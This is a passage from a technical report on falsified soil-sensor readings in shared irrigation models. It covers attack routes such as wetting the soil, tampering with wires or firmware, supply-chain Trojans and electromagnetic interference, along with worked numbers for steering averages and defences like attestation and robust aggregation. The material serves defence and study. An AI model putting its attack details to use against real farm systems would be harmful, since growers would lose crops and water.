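# Falsified soil sensor data in shared AI models: how one compromised sensor can steer a network, and how it can be detected and isolated

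## Soil sensors, shared models and irrigation decisions

Soil moisture sensors are probes that growers bury among a crop's roots to measure how much water the plants can reach. Each probe measures only the soil around it, so a farm installs several. Irrigation software pools their readings to forecast how the soil will dry, estimate moisture between the probes and decide when to open a valve. Because the readings feed one model, a wrong reading from a single probe can change how much water other fields get. Broken equipment can cause wrong readings, but a falsified reading is one that somebody deliberately makes different from the physical quantity being measured, whether at the probe, on its wire or in its firmware (the program stored on the device).

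### What soil-water tension measures

"Soil moisture" can mean volumetric water content, the share of the soil's volume that is water, or soil water potential, which describes the energy a plant needs to extract that water (Islam, Guerrieri and colleagues, 2025, *From Traditional Machine Learning to Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*). Soil-water tension is water potential with the minus sign dropped. UNH Extension's *Soil Moisture Sensors* describes it as a measure of how hard the plant has to work for its water. Tension is usually given in centibars (cbar), each equal to one kilopascal, and a higher figure means drier soil.

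The right response to a sensor reading depends on the soil. *Soil moisture monitoring to support irrigation scheduling* (Zamora Re, Peplin and Tomasek, 2026) gives typical thresholds for starting irrigation of 20–30 cbar in sandy loam, 30–50 cbar in loam and 50–60 cbar in clay. At 40 cbar, a sandy loam field is overdue for water, while a clay field can wait. Plants wilt permanently at around 1,500 cbar, far above the range that matters for irrigation.

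### From the probe to the valve

*Development and Field Validation of WaziSense, a Low-Cost Solar-Powered IoT Smart Tensiometer* (Ben Abdallah, Naui and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system, from soil sensor to pump, that the team ran on wheat, oranges and apples at three sites in Tunisia. It starts with a Watermark sensor, a widely used probe with two electrodes inside a sleeve of sand. Mississippi State University Extension's *Irrometer Watermark Series* explains that water moves between the soil and the sand until the tension is the same in both. Drier sand raises the electrical resistance between the electrodes, and a calibration equation converts that resistance into tension in centibars. This conversion assumes that the sand and the soil around it are equally dry.

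In WaziSense, a microcontroller beside the probe does the conversion and corrects for soil temperature. Every 15 minutes it sends the result by LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio link, to a gateway, a small computer on the farm that can serve up to 100 devices. The gateway stores the readings, copies them to a cloud service and runs the forecasting program. That program combines the tension record with weather data and past irrigation, and trains on a rolling mean of the grouped soil readings. It predicts when the soil will cross the grower's threshold. The system then recommends an amount of water, and an actuator runs the pump. A flow meter confirms the delivered volume to within 20%, but it cannot show whether the soil needed the water. In the third prototype, the sensor drives the irrigation controller automatically.

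In another common arrangement, described by Yu, Teng and colleagues (2025) in *Cloud–edge–device collaborative computing in smart agriculture*, field devices collect data, gateways make quick local decisions and cloud servers train the large models. Many of the links between them are encrypted. The controller in *Edge-Computing Smart Irrigation Controller Using LoRaWAN and LSTM*, for example, encrypts its radio traffic with AES-128, a standard cipher. Encryption protects a reading on its way to the server, but it doesn't show whether the reading was already false when it left the probe. Bhattacharjee and Das, in *Building a Unified Data Falsification Threat Landscape for IoT/CPS Applications*, say of sensor networks in general that neither cryptography nor signed software updates will detect a sensor that delivers false data.

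### Four forms of shared representation

A shared representation is any learned or computed summary that several devices contribute data to and all use. Four forms matter for irrigation.

A moisture map estimates soil moisture between probes. Software can interpolate, estimating each unmeasured spot as a weighted average of nearby measurements. *A Survey on Data-Driven Models for Soil Moisture Regression and Classification* (2026) describes kriging, which bases the weights on how the relation between measurements changes with distance, as the most widely used method. A physical model can also produce the map. In *SoilWaterNow*, Yu, Tilse and colleagues (2026) estimate root-zone moisture at 30-metre resolution across Australia's grain-growing regions from satellite, weather and soil data. They currently tune their model against satellite measurements and note that on-farm probes could be used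 instead, in which case a few probes would set parameters for the whole map.

Calibration constants convert a sensor's raw signal into a moisture figure. *A LoRaWAN-Enabled Capacitive Sensor Network for Soil Moisture and Groundwater Monitoring* (Abdanan Mehdizadeh, Mohammadi Moalezadeh and Ampatzidis, 2026) describes a network that applies them in the cloud instead of on the probe. If a system sets these constants by comparing neighbouring devices, one false reading can shift the constants applied to uncompromised devices.

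Jointly trained weights are the internal numbers of a forecasting model that several stations or farms train together. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data. In federated averaging, the clients send their weights, but not their data, to a server. The server averages the weights, usually counting clients with more data more heavily, and sends the result back for another round.

A common policy is a control rule that several zones share. Adaptive policies change with the data they receive, often through reinforcement learning (RL), in which software tries actions and adjusts its rule according to a reward. *A semi-centralized multi-agent RL framework for efficient irrigation scheduling* (2024) describes a system in which one central agent makes the daily yes-or-no irrigation decision for every zone and local agents set the amounts.

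### Faults and honest disagreement

A fault is an unintended wrong reading, caused for example by drift, a broken wire or a flat battery. A Watermark sensor that loses contact with the soil, or whose parts have aged, can report the wrong tension while appearing to work. In *Operational machine learning for park-scale irrigation to support urban cooling*, Koçyiğit, Javadi and colleagues (2025) run 202 soil sensors in a 40-hectare Sydney park and screen their readings for common symptoms of faults, including long gaps, values that stop changing, sudden spikes and numbers outside the valid range. Falsification can produce the same symptoms, and a single falsified reading may be identical to a faulty one. However, a person chooses the value and timing of a falsified reading, and can choose a value that none of these checks will detect.

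Correct readings can also differ between clients, for instance because their soils differ. Such data are called heterogeneous, and the differences can appear even within a single field. In *Within-Field Variability in Granular Matrix Sensor Data*, Lo, Pringle and colleagues (2020) analysed 14 to 23 sets of Watermark sensors at a time in two adjoining soybean fields in Mississippi. Each field covered 6 hectares, had a graded slope and lay on a single mapped soil type. Even so, some spots dried twice as fast as the field average, and others half as fast. The differences between locations also grew as the soil dried. At a mean tension of 50 cbar, their fitted relation gives a standard deviation of about 12 cbar between locations, even after averaging over three depths. The ranking of the spots stayed fairly stable except in the days after heavy rain, so a probe that always reads drier than its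 neighbours may simply be in drier ground.

Falsified readings are hard to detect by looking for outliers, because accurate readings from the driest part of the field are outliers too. Discarding every outlier would also discard the readings from the area that most needs water.

### The five-probe example

For example, five neighbouring fields share one irrigation block, and each has one probe. The controller waters the whole block when the mean soil water tension exceeds 50 cbar. All five fields are moist enough not to need water, but someone falsifies the readings from the fifth probe.

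| | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Field 5 | Mean | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True tension (cbar) | 30 | 32 | 34 | 36 | 38 | 34 | shut |
| Reported tension (cbar) | 30 | 32 | 34 | 36 | 138 | 54 | open |

All five fields get water, although none needs it. The four honest probes add up to 132 cbar, and the total has to pass 250 for the mean to pass 50, so the false value must exceed 118. A report of 138 is enough. It is also within the range of roughly 0 to 200 cbar that Zamora Re and colleagues give for this type of sensor, so a check for impossible values would let it through. A tensiometer, the older water-filled instrument, only works up to about 85 cbar, so the same check would catch any false value above 118.

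The rule in the example simplifies real advice. Lo and colleagues note that growers often hear they should wait to irrigate until the average tension over the root zone passes a threshold. University of Arkansas Extension gives a threshold of 60 cbar for silt loams and clays but calls it overly conservative. Those averages combine readings from several depths, whereas the example averages across fields. *An Embedded Industrial Irrigation System with Weather-Integrated Intelligent Scheduling* (2026) describes a system that instead uses the median of four sensors. This is a simple case of robust aggregation, which combines contributions in a way that limits the effect of a few extreme ones.

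The false reading needed to open the valve depends on the number of probes and how dry the soil is. Adding probes dilutes the false reading. With nine honest probes averaging 34 cbar, a tenth would have to report more than 194 cbar, and with ten honest probes, an eleventh would have to report more than 210 cbar, which is off the sensor's scale. In dry weather, a smaller change is enough. If the true mean has already reached 48 cbar, adding a little over 10 cbar to one of the five probes opens the valve, and that is less than the ordinary spread between honest probes at different locations in the Mississippi fields. An attacker who waits for such a day can therefore succeed with a small change, although it only brings irrigation forward a bit.

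False readings can also prevent irrigation. Suppose the five fields are actually at 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60 cbar, a mean of 56, and the last probe reports 0. The mean drops to 44 and the valve stays shut over five dry fields. This attack stops working as the soil dries, because a tension reading cannot go below zero. Once the other four probes average more than 62.5 cbar, the valve opens whatever the fifth reports.

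The attack succeeds partly because the controller averages soil tension rather than water content. Ben Abdallah and colleagues found that water content fell with the logarithm of tension in their Tunisian soils, so each equal loss of water raises the tension by a larger amount as the soil dries. If the controller converted all five reports to water content along a curve of that shape and averaged those figures, the mean would correspond to about 44 cbar and the valve would stay shut. The fifth probe would have to report about 266 cbar to open the valve, which is more than the sensor can report.

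### One wrong action or a lasting change

In the example, the controller uses the false value once and waters the block. If the grower replaces the probe the next morning, the mean again reflects actual soil conditions, and the damage is limited to one unnecessary irrigation.

When the system also learns from the readings, a single false value has less effect, but the effect of a persistent one lasts longer. A ten-day rolling average of daily means is about the simplest learned value. If the controller acts on that average and the true daily mean stays at 34 cbar, one false day at 54 cbar raises the average to 36, where it stays until that day drops out of the window, and the valve never opens. Ten false days in a row raise the average to 54. If the grower then installs a working probe, the average is still 52 after the first day of correct readings, so the block gets water it does not need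 even though every sensor now works. The average takes ten days to return to 34.

Koçyiğit and colleagues use a window of this kind at the Sydney park, where they retrain their forecasting models every afternoon on the last 200 to 900 hours of data. A false value that slips past the screening can therefore stay in the training data for between eight days and more than five weeks. Each sensor has its own forecasting model, so most of the harm is limited to the falsified sensor's own forecasts. But when a sensor fails, a small neural network fills in for it, using readings from the one other sensor whose record is most informative about it. If somebody had falsified that other sensor's readings, the false values would affect the estimates for a spot where nobody had touched the hardware. Operators can still override the proposed watering times, which go to about 200 sprinkler stations.

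False readings drop out of a rolling window after a fixed time, but they can affect jointly trained weights for longer. If each round of training starts from the previous weights, the effect remains until training on enough accurate data removes it. Unplugging the probe does not remove this effect, so isolating a suspect device also means stopping its data from influencing shared models and decisions, and undoing the influence they have already had.

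### What the attacker controls

This report assumes an attacker who controls one sensor or a few, but not the server. The attacker can choose what those sensors report and when, but cannot change the averaging rule, read the other farms' data from the server or open the valve directly. Taking over a gateway would be a larger attack because, as Bhattacharjee and Das point out, whoever controls an intermediate aggregator can alter many devices' data at once. They also note that the share of compromised devices depends on the size of the network. One probe is a fifth of the sensors in the example block and half a percent of those in the Sydney park.

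Training a model on falsified readings is data poisoning, an attack that corrupts the data a model learns from. A station with a falsified probe still runs the training procedure correctly, but it trains on false readings and sends the resulting weights to the server. A Byzantine participant is a stronger adversary because it may send anything. It could skip training and submit weights a thousand times too large. To do that, an attacker needs control of the software that trains and reports. Attestation is meant to expose such tampering by providing evidence, usually cryptographic, that a device runs the expected software on the expected hardware. It offers little help if the software is intact and the false signal comes in through the probe's wire.

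Researchers test both adversaries, but their results transfer in only one direction. A guarantee that holds against Byzantine participants also covers falsified sensors at the same number of clients, because bad data can only produce updates that a Byzantine participant could also send. However, an attack that requires Byzantine powers may be impossible for someone who controls only a sensor.

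## Laboratory tests of falsifying a sensor at the hardware

An attacker who wants a probe to report 138 cbar instead of 38 can falsify the reading at several points between the soil and the server. Encrypting the radio link protects only against changes made on that link, because a value changed earlier is already false when the device encrypts it.

### Where a reading can become false

| Where the value changes | Access the attacker needs | Does encrypting the radio link help? |
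|---|---|---|
| Soil around the probe | A visit to the probe | No |
| Sensing element and amplifier | Closeness, usually without contact | No |
| Wire from probe to device | The cable, or equipment connected to it | No |
| Firmware | The device or its update channel | No |
| Supply chain | The factory or a shipment | No |
| Radio link | Radio range, or a computer on the same network | Yes, if the system also authenticates messages and the keys stay secret |

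Changing the soil around the probe takes the least skill. *Piping Botnet* (Nassi, Sror and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of pouring water on a moisture sensor. The probe then correctly measures the soil it touches, but that soil no longer represents the field. Water only lowers the tension, so pouring it can keep a valve shut, as in the five-probe example where a reading of 0 left five dry fields without irrigation. To open the valve, the attacker would have to dry out the soil around the probe, which is harder.

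*Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) calls this kind of attack in-band injection, because the attacker acts on the property the sensor is supposed to measure. In out-of-band injection, the attacker exploits a hardware flaw without changing that property. Wires, for example, can act as unintended antennas. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such flaws, reports that researchers have exploited this effect in sensing elements, amplifier wires, analogue-to-digital converters and communication cables. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) explains that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself or the analogue connection from the sensor.

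The wire is often unprotected even when it carries digital data. Many industrial sensors report through a 4–20 mA loop, where the size of an electric current represents the measured value. Others use digital protocols such as Modbus, common in industrial equipment, or SDI-12, common in environmental sensors. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) lists ten ways of connecting field equipment in greenhouses and indoor farms. Nine, including these three, have no authentication or encryption. A controller reading a 4–20 mA loop therefore cannot verify that the current came from the sensor. The paper's threat catalogue includes a false current that makes carbon dioxide appear too low, so that the controller releases more of it. Vakhnovskyi derived the catalogue from the design of one company's platform, so it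 shows which attacks the protocols allow but does not measure how often they would succeed.

An attacker with access to the wiring can also do damage without inventing any data. *NoiSense* (2017) lists replacing a sensor and swapping two sensors among the attacks that require physical access. If an attacker swapped the connections of two probes, one in a moist field and one in a dry field, both readings would be real. The mean in the five-probe example would stay the same, and so the decision to irrigate would not change. But a moisture map would show the two fields reversed, and a controller with a separate valve for each field would water the wrong one.

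Firmware turns the electrical signal into a number, and Bhattacharjee and Das point out that tampering with the firmware can alter that conversion. The attacker needs access to the device or a way to send it software. Requiring signed updates blocks software the manufacturer did not approve, but does not stop an attacker who works for the manufacturer or has its signing key.

An attacker in the supply chain can alter a sensor's hardware before the grower buys it. *SenTrojan* (2026) tested hardware Trojans, which are hidden changes to a circuit, in several types of sensor. In temperature sensors, the modified circuits produced errors 4.9 times as large as those caused by interference alone. An inclination sensor with a Trojan gave errors of up to 159 degrees, while an unmodified one stayed stable under the same interference. Supply-chain access is hard to get, but a single altered production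 run could reach many farms.

### Interference tests on temperature sensors

*Trick or Heat?* (Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) reports the most detailed of these experiments, which used electromagnetic interference to change the readings of temperature sensors without touching them. Temperature sensors produce weak signals, so they need an amplifier. An amplifier is not perfectly linear, so part of its output depends on the square of the input. The square of an alternating voltage is never negative, so its average is above zero. Rapidly alternating interference can therefore leave a steady offset in the amplifier's output, an effect called rectification. Filters remove the rapid part, but the steady offset remains and looks like an ordinary change in temperature.

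The offset is roughly proportional to the power the circuit picks up. That power falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the offset to about a quarter. The offset can push the reading up or down, depending on the interference.

The team first built a simple temperature circuit and fed interference directly into different parts of it to find where it could enter. It entered through the sensor wire and the shared power lines. They then repeated the test from a distance, tested commercial sensor boards, and finally tested ten finished products. These included an infant incubator, laboratory equipment, thermometers for monitoring medicines, a 3D printer and three consumer temperature controllers.

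The researchers could control the false value as well as disturb the true one. In one test, they varied the interference so that a graph of the recorded temperature spelled the word "HI". An attacker with this much control could send a shared model a plausible series of readings instead of obvious noise.

The incubator test showed how automatic control can hide an error. The incubator heated its air to 38.5 °C when the team made the skin temperature reading too low, and cooled it to 29 °C when they made the reading too high. The incubator was designed to sound an alarm if the reading moved more than 1 °C from the target, but either attack could avoid setting it off if the error grew slowly. The heating system would keep bringing the false reading back to the target, so the display would look normal while the actual temperature moved away. An irrigation controller could hide a false reading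 in the same way. If a probe always reported soil tension 20 cbar too high, the controller would keep the soil about 20 cbar wetter than the grower wanted, while the recorded tension looked right.

The products varied widely in how vulnerable they were. At a distance of 10 cm, the largest error in a well-shielded laboratory refrigerator was 3.3 °C, while one consumer controller was off by more than 80 °C. The maximum distance at which the team could shift a reading by half a degree ranged from 25 cm to an estimated 16 metres. One commercial board for metal resistance sensors showed no stable error under remote interference, and the team could cause one only by feeding interference directly into its terminals. But several products that use thermistors, which also work by changing resistance, were vulnerable, so measuring by resistance doesn't in itself make a sensor safe.

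### What carries over to a soil probe

None of these experiments used a soil moisture probe. The closest evidence comes from Tu and colleagues, who also tested two laboratory scales and a pH meter. They changed the weight readings by several grams and raised the pH reading by 0.42. This suggests that other sensors with weak, amplified signals may share the problem, but it doesn't show whether a soil probe would be affected or by how much.

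Soil covers the sensing element of a buried probe, but the probe's cable still comes to the surface. Tu and colleagues found that external probes and their wiring usually made a system more susceptible to interference. They also describe an earlier test by Delsing and colleagues, in which the weak point was a long unshielded cable connecting a wireless sensor node to its temperature sensor. WaziSense keeps this cable short by placing its microcontroller beside the probe. A farm that runs long cables to a central controller exposes more wire to interference.

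Another obstacle is that interference changes a reading only while it is present. To open the valve in the rolling-average example, the attacker would have to interfere with every reading for more than a week. Altered firmware keeps producing false readings after the attacker has left, and so does wetted soil until it dries.

In 2019, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noted that researchers had publicly demonstrated out-of-band attacks only in laboratories. Xiao and colleagues cite later work suggesting that many of these attacks may be less practical elsewhere. They also found that most studies assume the attacker has already examined an identical device or read its documentation, and can tell from the system's behaviour whether the attack is working. That may be difficult with a soil probe, because it often has no display and the valve may not respond for days.

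Remote interference is useful to an attacker mainly because it does not require touching the sensor. This matters in a hospital, where staff would notice a stranger handling an incubator. In an unattended field, however, anyone close enough to interfere with a probe can probably reach it. For most farms, wetted soil, swapped wires and altered devices therefore seem more realistic threats than electromagnetic interference.

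### The 2018 study of irrigation controllers

Nassi and colleagues studied a much larger attack, in which someone takes over many irrigation systems at once to drain a city's water supply. They tested three commercial controllers: GreenIQ, RainMachine and BlueSpray. A program on another computer on the same local network could recognise the controllers within 15 minutes and make them start watering. The team did not test the attack on a water supply, but calculated from the average flow of a sprinkler that 1,355 sprinklers could empty a standard water tower in an hour.

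A controller can act on false data while working exactly as designed. In one test, researchers set up a RainMachine controller for London in winter, and it planned no watering for the coming week. When they replaced its weather forecast with a false one showing temperatures of up to 50 °C, it scheduled watering. In a second test, they redirected the controller's forecast request so it received a real forecast for a city in Algeria. The reply included the city's coordinates, but the controller did not check them and again scheduled watering.

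The paper discusses how attackers might spoof soil moisture sensors, but the team did not test this. SecurityWeek's *Smart Irrigation Systems Expose Water Utilities to Attacks*, a news report on the study, nevertheless says they found that attackers could do it. The team thought such spoofing was impractical on a large scale. Controllers at the time supported only wired sensors, so changing the sensors' messages required access to each sensor's cable. Changing what the sensors measured would require many people to visit them during the attack. Compromising large numbers of the sensors themselves would require a supply-chain attack, which the team considered difficult.

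These objections apply to an attack on thousands of separate systems. The team explicitly excluded attacks on a single irrigation system because the damage would be limited to one user's water bill. But if one probe supplies data to a model that many fields or farms use, the attacker may need only one cable or one visit, so the difficulty of reaching thousands of sensors offers little protection.

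Nassi and colleagues expected the next generation of controllers to accept wireless sensors, which would let attackers change readings remotely. Wireless soil sensors such as WaziSense, which sends its readings by LoRa, are now in use. *A Perspective on Security of Smart Farming* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2025) lists Wi-Fi, LTE, Bluetooth and ZigBee among the other links that farms use. The objection about cables therefore no longer holds everywhere. However, encryption can help protect radio links, so an attacker has to find one without proper protection or get hold of its keys.

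According to Bhattacharjee and Das, small devices often lack good sources of randomness, which can make their keys guessable, and they cite a finding that one in 172 device certificates was compromised. Installing keys at the factory avoids the randomness problem but gives someone in the supply chain a chance to tamper with them. Wireless probes have therefore made remote falsification possible where the link is weak, but they have not made it easier to wet the soil around thousands of probes or to alter the probes in the factory.

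The 2018 attacks relied largely on unencrypted connections, some of which were soon fixed. GreenIQ told the team it would encrypt the connection to its server and close the remote-access port they had used. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute, which supplied the forecasts in the RainMachine tests, moved its service to an encrypted connection in June 2018.

### Shielding, filters and interference detectors

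A metal enclosure blocks some interference, but it needs openings for cables, controls and ventilation. In the tests by Tu and colleagues, interference from a metre away entered a laboratory oven through small gaps and made it read 5.6 °C too high, despite metal panels and extra foil around the sensor wire. The errors were much smaller in the better-shielded refrigerator and thermal chamber. This suggests that good shielding helps but doesn't block everything, although the products also differed in other ways that may have affected the errors. The products' filters also let some interference through to the amplifier.

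The team also designed a detector that senses interference near the sensor and warns the system not to rely on the reading. They simulated it, then built a prototype that picked up one interfering signal from 3 metres away. This shows that the idea can work, but not how many attacks the detector would miss or how often ordinary radio equipment would set it off. Researchers are also developing detectors for other hardware, such as the one for cameras in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026).

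The cost of protecting sensors is a particular problem on farms. Li and colleagues conclude that most existing defences are unsuitable for simple sensors because they address only one type of injected signal and often need extra hardware.

### Challenge-response checks

Some sensors, such as radar, send out a signal and measure what comes back. A challenge-response check makes this signal unpredictable, for example by briefly stopping transmission at random times. If the sensor receives a response during the pause, the response must come from somewhere else. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) relies on the attacker's equipment being unable to react instantly to a random change.

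The idea could in principle work with a Watermark sensor. The reading device has to pass a current through the probe to measure its resistance, so any signal that remains when the current is off must be interference. But the 2016 work assumes that the attacker cannot touch the sensor or easily change what it measures. Neither assumption is safe for a probe in an open field. If somebody wets the soil around the probe, it will respond correctly to every challenge and still give a misleading reading.

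### Attestation and tamper-evident housings

Attestation checks the device instead of the signal. A server sends the device a new random number. Protected hardware in the device calculates a fingerprint of the installed software and uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint together with the random number. The server compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. Because the random number is new each time, an altered device cannot reuse an answer from before the alteration.

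Checking a sensor's software can expose changed firmware. The sensor still passes if an attacker wets the soil, swaps the probe, puts a false current on the wire or induces interference in the amplifier, because none of these changes the software.

It can still limit what an attacker can do to a shared model. If the check covers the program that trains the model, a client that passes is probably following the training procedure. The attacker is then limited to data poisoning and loses the wider powers of a Byzantine participant. This protection works only if the key stored in the hardware stays secret, and it raises the price of each device. Bhattacharjee and Das note that secure hardware becomes expensive across a large network, especially one that combines devices from tens or hundreds of manufacturers.

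Tamper-evident housings protect some of the parts that attestation cannot check, but not the soil. For older analogue wiring, Vakhnovskyi recommends metal conduit and enclosures that show when someone has opened them. These make it harder to reach the wire without leaving a trace, but a broken seal helps only if somebody inspects it or a switch reports it.

### Redundant probes that use different physics

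A second probe helps only if the attack doesn't affect both in the same way. Tu and colleagues tested a thermal chamber with two temperature sensors of the same type in different places, one behind an inner metal panel. The interference shifted both readings at once and by similar amounts, so comparing them would not have revealed the attack.

Sensors that measure different quantities provide a stronger check when a known relationship connects their readings. Li and colleagues describe a method by Tharayil and colleagues that compares a gyroscope, which measures rotation, with a magnetometer, which measures magnetic field. Because both respond to the same movement, a false signal in one can break the expected relationship between them. The method requires no hardware changes.

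A grower could pair a soil tension probe with one that measures water content. If tension jumped from 38 to 138 cbar while water content stayed the same, at least one reading would be suspect. The check would need a tolerance, because the curve linking the two quantities differs between soils and between wetting and drying, and the two probes never sample exactly the same soil. An attacker could use that tolerance to hide a small change.

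Wetting the soil around both probes would also defeat the check, since both readings would move along the expected curve. The system needs evidence from outside the wetted patch to detect this. Vakhnovskyi suggests using cameras to compare the crop's growth with the growth expected from the sensor readings. Plants wilting while the probe shows moist soil would be a strong sign that the reading does not represent the field, but by then the crop has already lacked water.

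## What has been proved about one false input and the rules that limit it

A probe in wetted soil can pass most hardware checks, so some false readings will reach the software that combines data from many devices. How far one false value can move the result depends on the rule the software uses to combine the data. Researchers have proved how far it can move under the common rules, along with some limits that no rule can avoid.

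### One node that never changes its value

Some networks have no central server. Each device, or node, keeps its own estimate of a shared quantity and compares it with its neighbours' estimates. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, analysed the standard way for such nodes to reach agreement. Every node has a cost, a function that is lowest at the value that best fits its own data. The network looks for the single value that makes the average cost as low as possible. In each round, a node averages its own estimate with its neighbours' and then takes a small step that lowers its own cost:

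xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) − αₜ dᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the estimate of node i in round t, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. The term dᵢ(t) is the slope of the node's own cost function, and αₜ is the step size, which shrinks towards zero so that the nodes can settle on one value. If every node follows the rule, and the network, weights and step sizes meet standard conditions, all the estimates reach the best shared value.

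Sundaram and Gharesifard proved that one node can override all the others by never changing its estimate. The other nodes keep averaging this fixed value into their own estimates. Only a node's own objective function pulls its estimate toward its data, and that pull fades as the step size shrinks. The result requires the network to be "rooted" at the fixed node, meaning that its value can reach every other node, directly or through others.

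For example, suppose two honest nodes start at 30 and 34 cbar and a third stays at 138. All three are connected and use equal weights. Leaving out the cost step, both honest nodes move to 67.3 in the first round, then to 90.9, 106.6 and 117.1. Their gap to 138 shrinks by a third each round and is under 1 cbar after 12 rounds. A server that averaged the three original readings once would stop at 67.3, but here each round averages values that the false reading has already shifted. Even if each honest node moved a tenth of the way back to its own reading after every round, both would settle between 111 and 112 cbar.

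Adding honest nodes slows this down but doesn't stop it. With 19, the gap shrinks by a twentieth each round and still goes to zero. *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning* (Shalom, Leshem and Bajwa, 2023) reports a similar result in simulations with a central server. One client gradually replaced its honest weights with those of a false model that labelled every handwritten digit as a 9. The attack took longer with more honest clients, but it succeeded even against 19.

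In both cases the attacker needs control of the device's software. If somebody falsifies only the probe's readings, the software still follows the update rule and moves its estimate towards its neighbours' estimates.

### Why an exact method can be steered undetected

The second result by Sundaram and Gharesifard matters more for falsified sensors, because the attacker can follow every step of the procedure correctly. If a method always finds the exact best value when all nodes are honest, a single compromised node can make the whole network settle on any value the attacker chooses, and no other node can detect it.

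The proof relies on the fact that the slopes of all the costs add up to zero at the best shared value. The attacker picks a target, works out the sum of the other nodes' slopes at that target, and pretends to have a cost whose slope there cancels the sum. The target is then the exact answer to the false problem, so the method finds it. The other nodes cannot detect the false cost, because an honest node with different data could have had the same one.

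The five-probe example works in the same way. If the best shared value is the one that minimizes the total squared distance to the readings, it is their mean. The four honest readings of 30, 32, 34 and 36 cbar fall below 54 by a total of 84. To move the mean to 54, the attacker must therefore report a value 84 above it, which is the false reading of 138 cbar in the example.

The theorem gives the attacker more freedom than a soil probe does. It assumes that the attacker knows every other node's cost function and can pretend to have almost any cost function of its own. A probe that reports between 0 and 200 cbar can only move the mean to between 26.4 and 66.4. But an attacker who wants to push the mean above 50 needs only a rough guess at the other readings. "Undetected" refers only to the messages within the network, so a second kind of sensor or a visit to the field could still reveal the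 false reading.

The theorem means that any method that limits what one node can do must sometimes miss the best answer, even when every node is honest.

### Rules that limit a single input

When one of n inputs changes, their plain mean changes by 1/n of that amount. Adding uncompromised probes therefore shrinks the effect of a false reading, but only the range of values the sensor can report limits how large that effect can be. Model weights have no such range, so a client that can send any weights can produce any average unless the server restricts them.

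Robust aggregation rules limit the effect of a false input by discarding inputs or reducing their influence. The table shows the results of several rules for reports of 30, 32, 34, 36 and 138 cbar. Here, n is the number of inputs and f is the number of false inputs the rule allows for.

| Rule | What it does | False inputs it can handle | Result (cbar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages everything | None | 54 |
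| Median | Takes the middle value | Fewer than half | 34 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the f highest and f lowest, averages the rest | f, if n is more than 2f | 34 |
| Krum | Picks the input closest to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours | f, if n is more than 2f + 2 | 32 or 34 |
| FABA | Removes the input farthest from the mean, f times, then averages | Fewer than a third | 33 |
| SMEA | Averages the n − f inputs that agree best | Fewer than half | 33 |

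If the number of false inputs stays within the limit, the median and trimmed mean are guaranteed to fall within the range of the honest inputs. In this example, both stay in an even narrower range, between 32 and 34, whatever the fifth probe reports.

A server can apply either rule to each model weight separately. Each weight then stays within the range of honest clients' values for that weight, but the combined model may not resemble any client's model.

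Krum avoids this problem by choosing one client's whole update. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. With five clients and one attacker, it counts the two nearest neighbours. Honest readings of 32 and 34 tie for the lowest score, at 8, while 138 scores over 21,000. Blanchard and colleagues, who introduced Krum in 2017, proved that the chosen update points in roughly the right direction on average. Their proof assumes that honest updates are independent estimates of the same quantity and don't scatter too widely. These assumptions may not hold for stations on different soils.

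Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) measures how widely each group of updates spreads in its most variable direction and chooses the group with the smallest spread. When each update is a single number, this is the group with the smallest variance.

### Filtering between neighbours

Without a server, each node must discard suspect values itself. In Sundaram and Gharesifard's local filtering, each node assumes that at most F of its neighbours are adversarial. It drops the F highest of the neighbours' values above its own and the F lowest of those below, or all the values on a side that has fewer than F. It then averages the remaining values with its own and takes the usual step to reduce its cost function.

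In the three-node example with F set to 1, the node at 30 drops the 138, averages its own value with 34 and moves to 32. The node at 34 has one neighbour above it and one below, so it drops both and stays at 34. In the next rounds the lower node moves to 33 and then 33.5, approaching 34, and neither node ever includes the 138 in an average.

Filtering can also cut honest nodes off from each other, so the network needs enough connections. Sundaram and Gharesifard call a network r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group. They proved that honest nodes reach agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. A node drops values from at most 2F neighbours, so one with 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group still uses a value from at least one of them. A network of five nodes, each connected to all the others,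 meets this condition for F = 1.

This guarantee holds even if the adversarial nodes send different values to different neighbours. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) note in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience* that an attacker can do this over direct links between two nodes, while a node with a simple fault sends every neighbour the same wrong value. A device with a falsified probe also sends every neighbour the same value, because its software still works and passes on one reading.

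If the adversarial nodes broadcast the same value to everyone and there are at most F in the whole network, a different condition is necessary and sufficient. For any two separate groups of nodes, either every node in one group has at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group, or at least F + 1 nodes across the two groups have that many neighbours outside their own group. The three-node network meets this condition for F = 1.

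When either condition holds, the honest nodes end up within the range of the values that suit their own data best, but the attacker can still choose where in that range they go. Sundaram and Gharesifard give an example with five fully connected nodes. Three honest nodes prefer 0, a fourth honest node prefers 9, and the fifth is adversarial. While the adversarial node agrees with the majority, the others drop the fourth node's value as extreme, and the honest nodes move towards 0. When the adversarial node moves above the fourth node, the others drop the adversarial value instead, so the fourth node's value counts again and the honest nodes move up. By switching back and forth, the attacker can keep the network from ever settling.

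A trimmed mean has the same weakness. Suppose three honest probes read 34 cbar, a fourth honest probe in a dry field reads 80, and the fifth is false. If the false probe reports 34, the rule drops the 80 and gives 34. If it reports 80 or more, the rule keeps one reading of 80 and gives 49.3, just below the valve's threshold. The attacker can't push the result outside the range of honest readings, but can decide whether the dry field's reading affects it.

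### When honest fields differ

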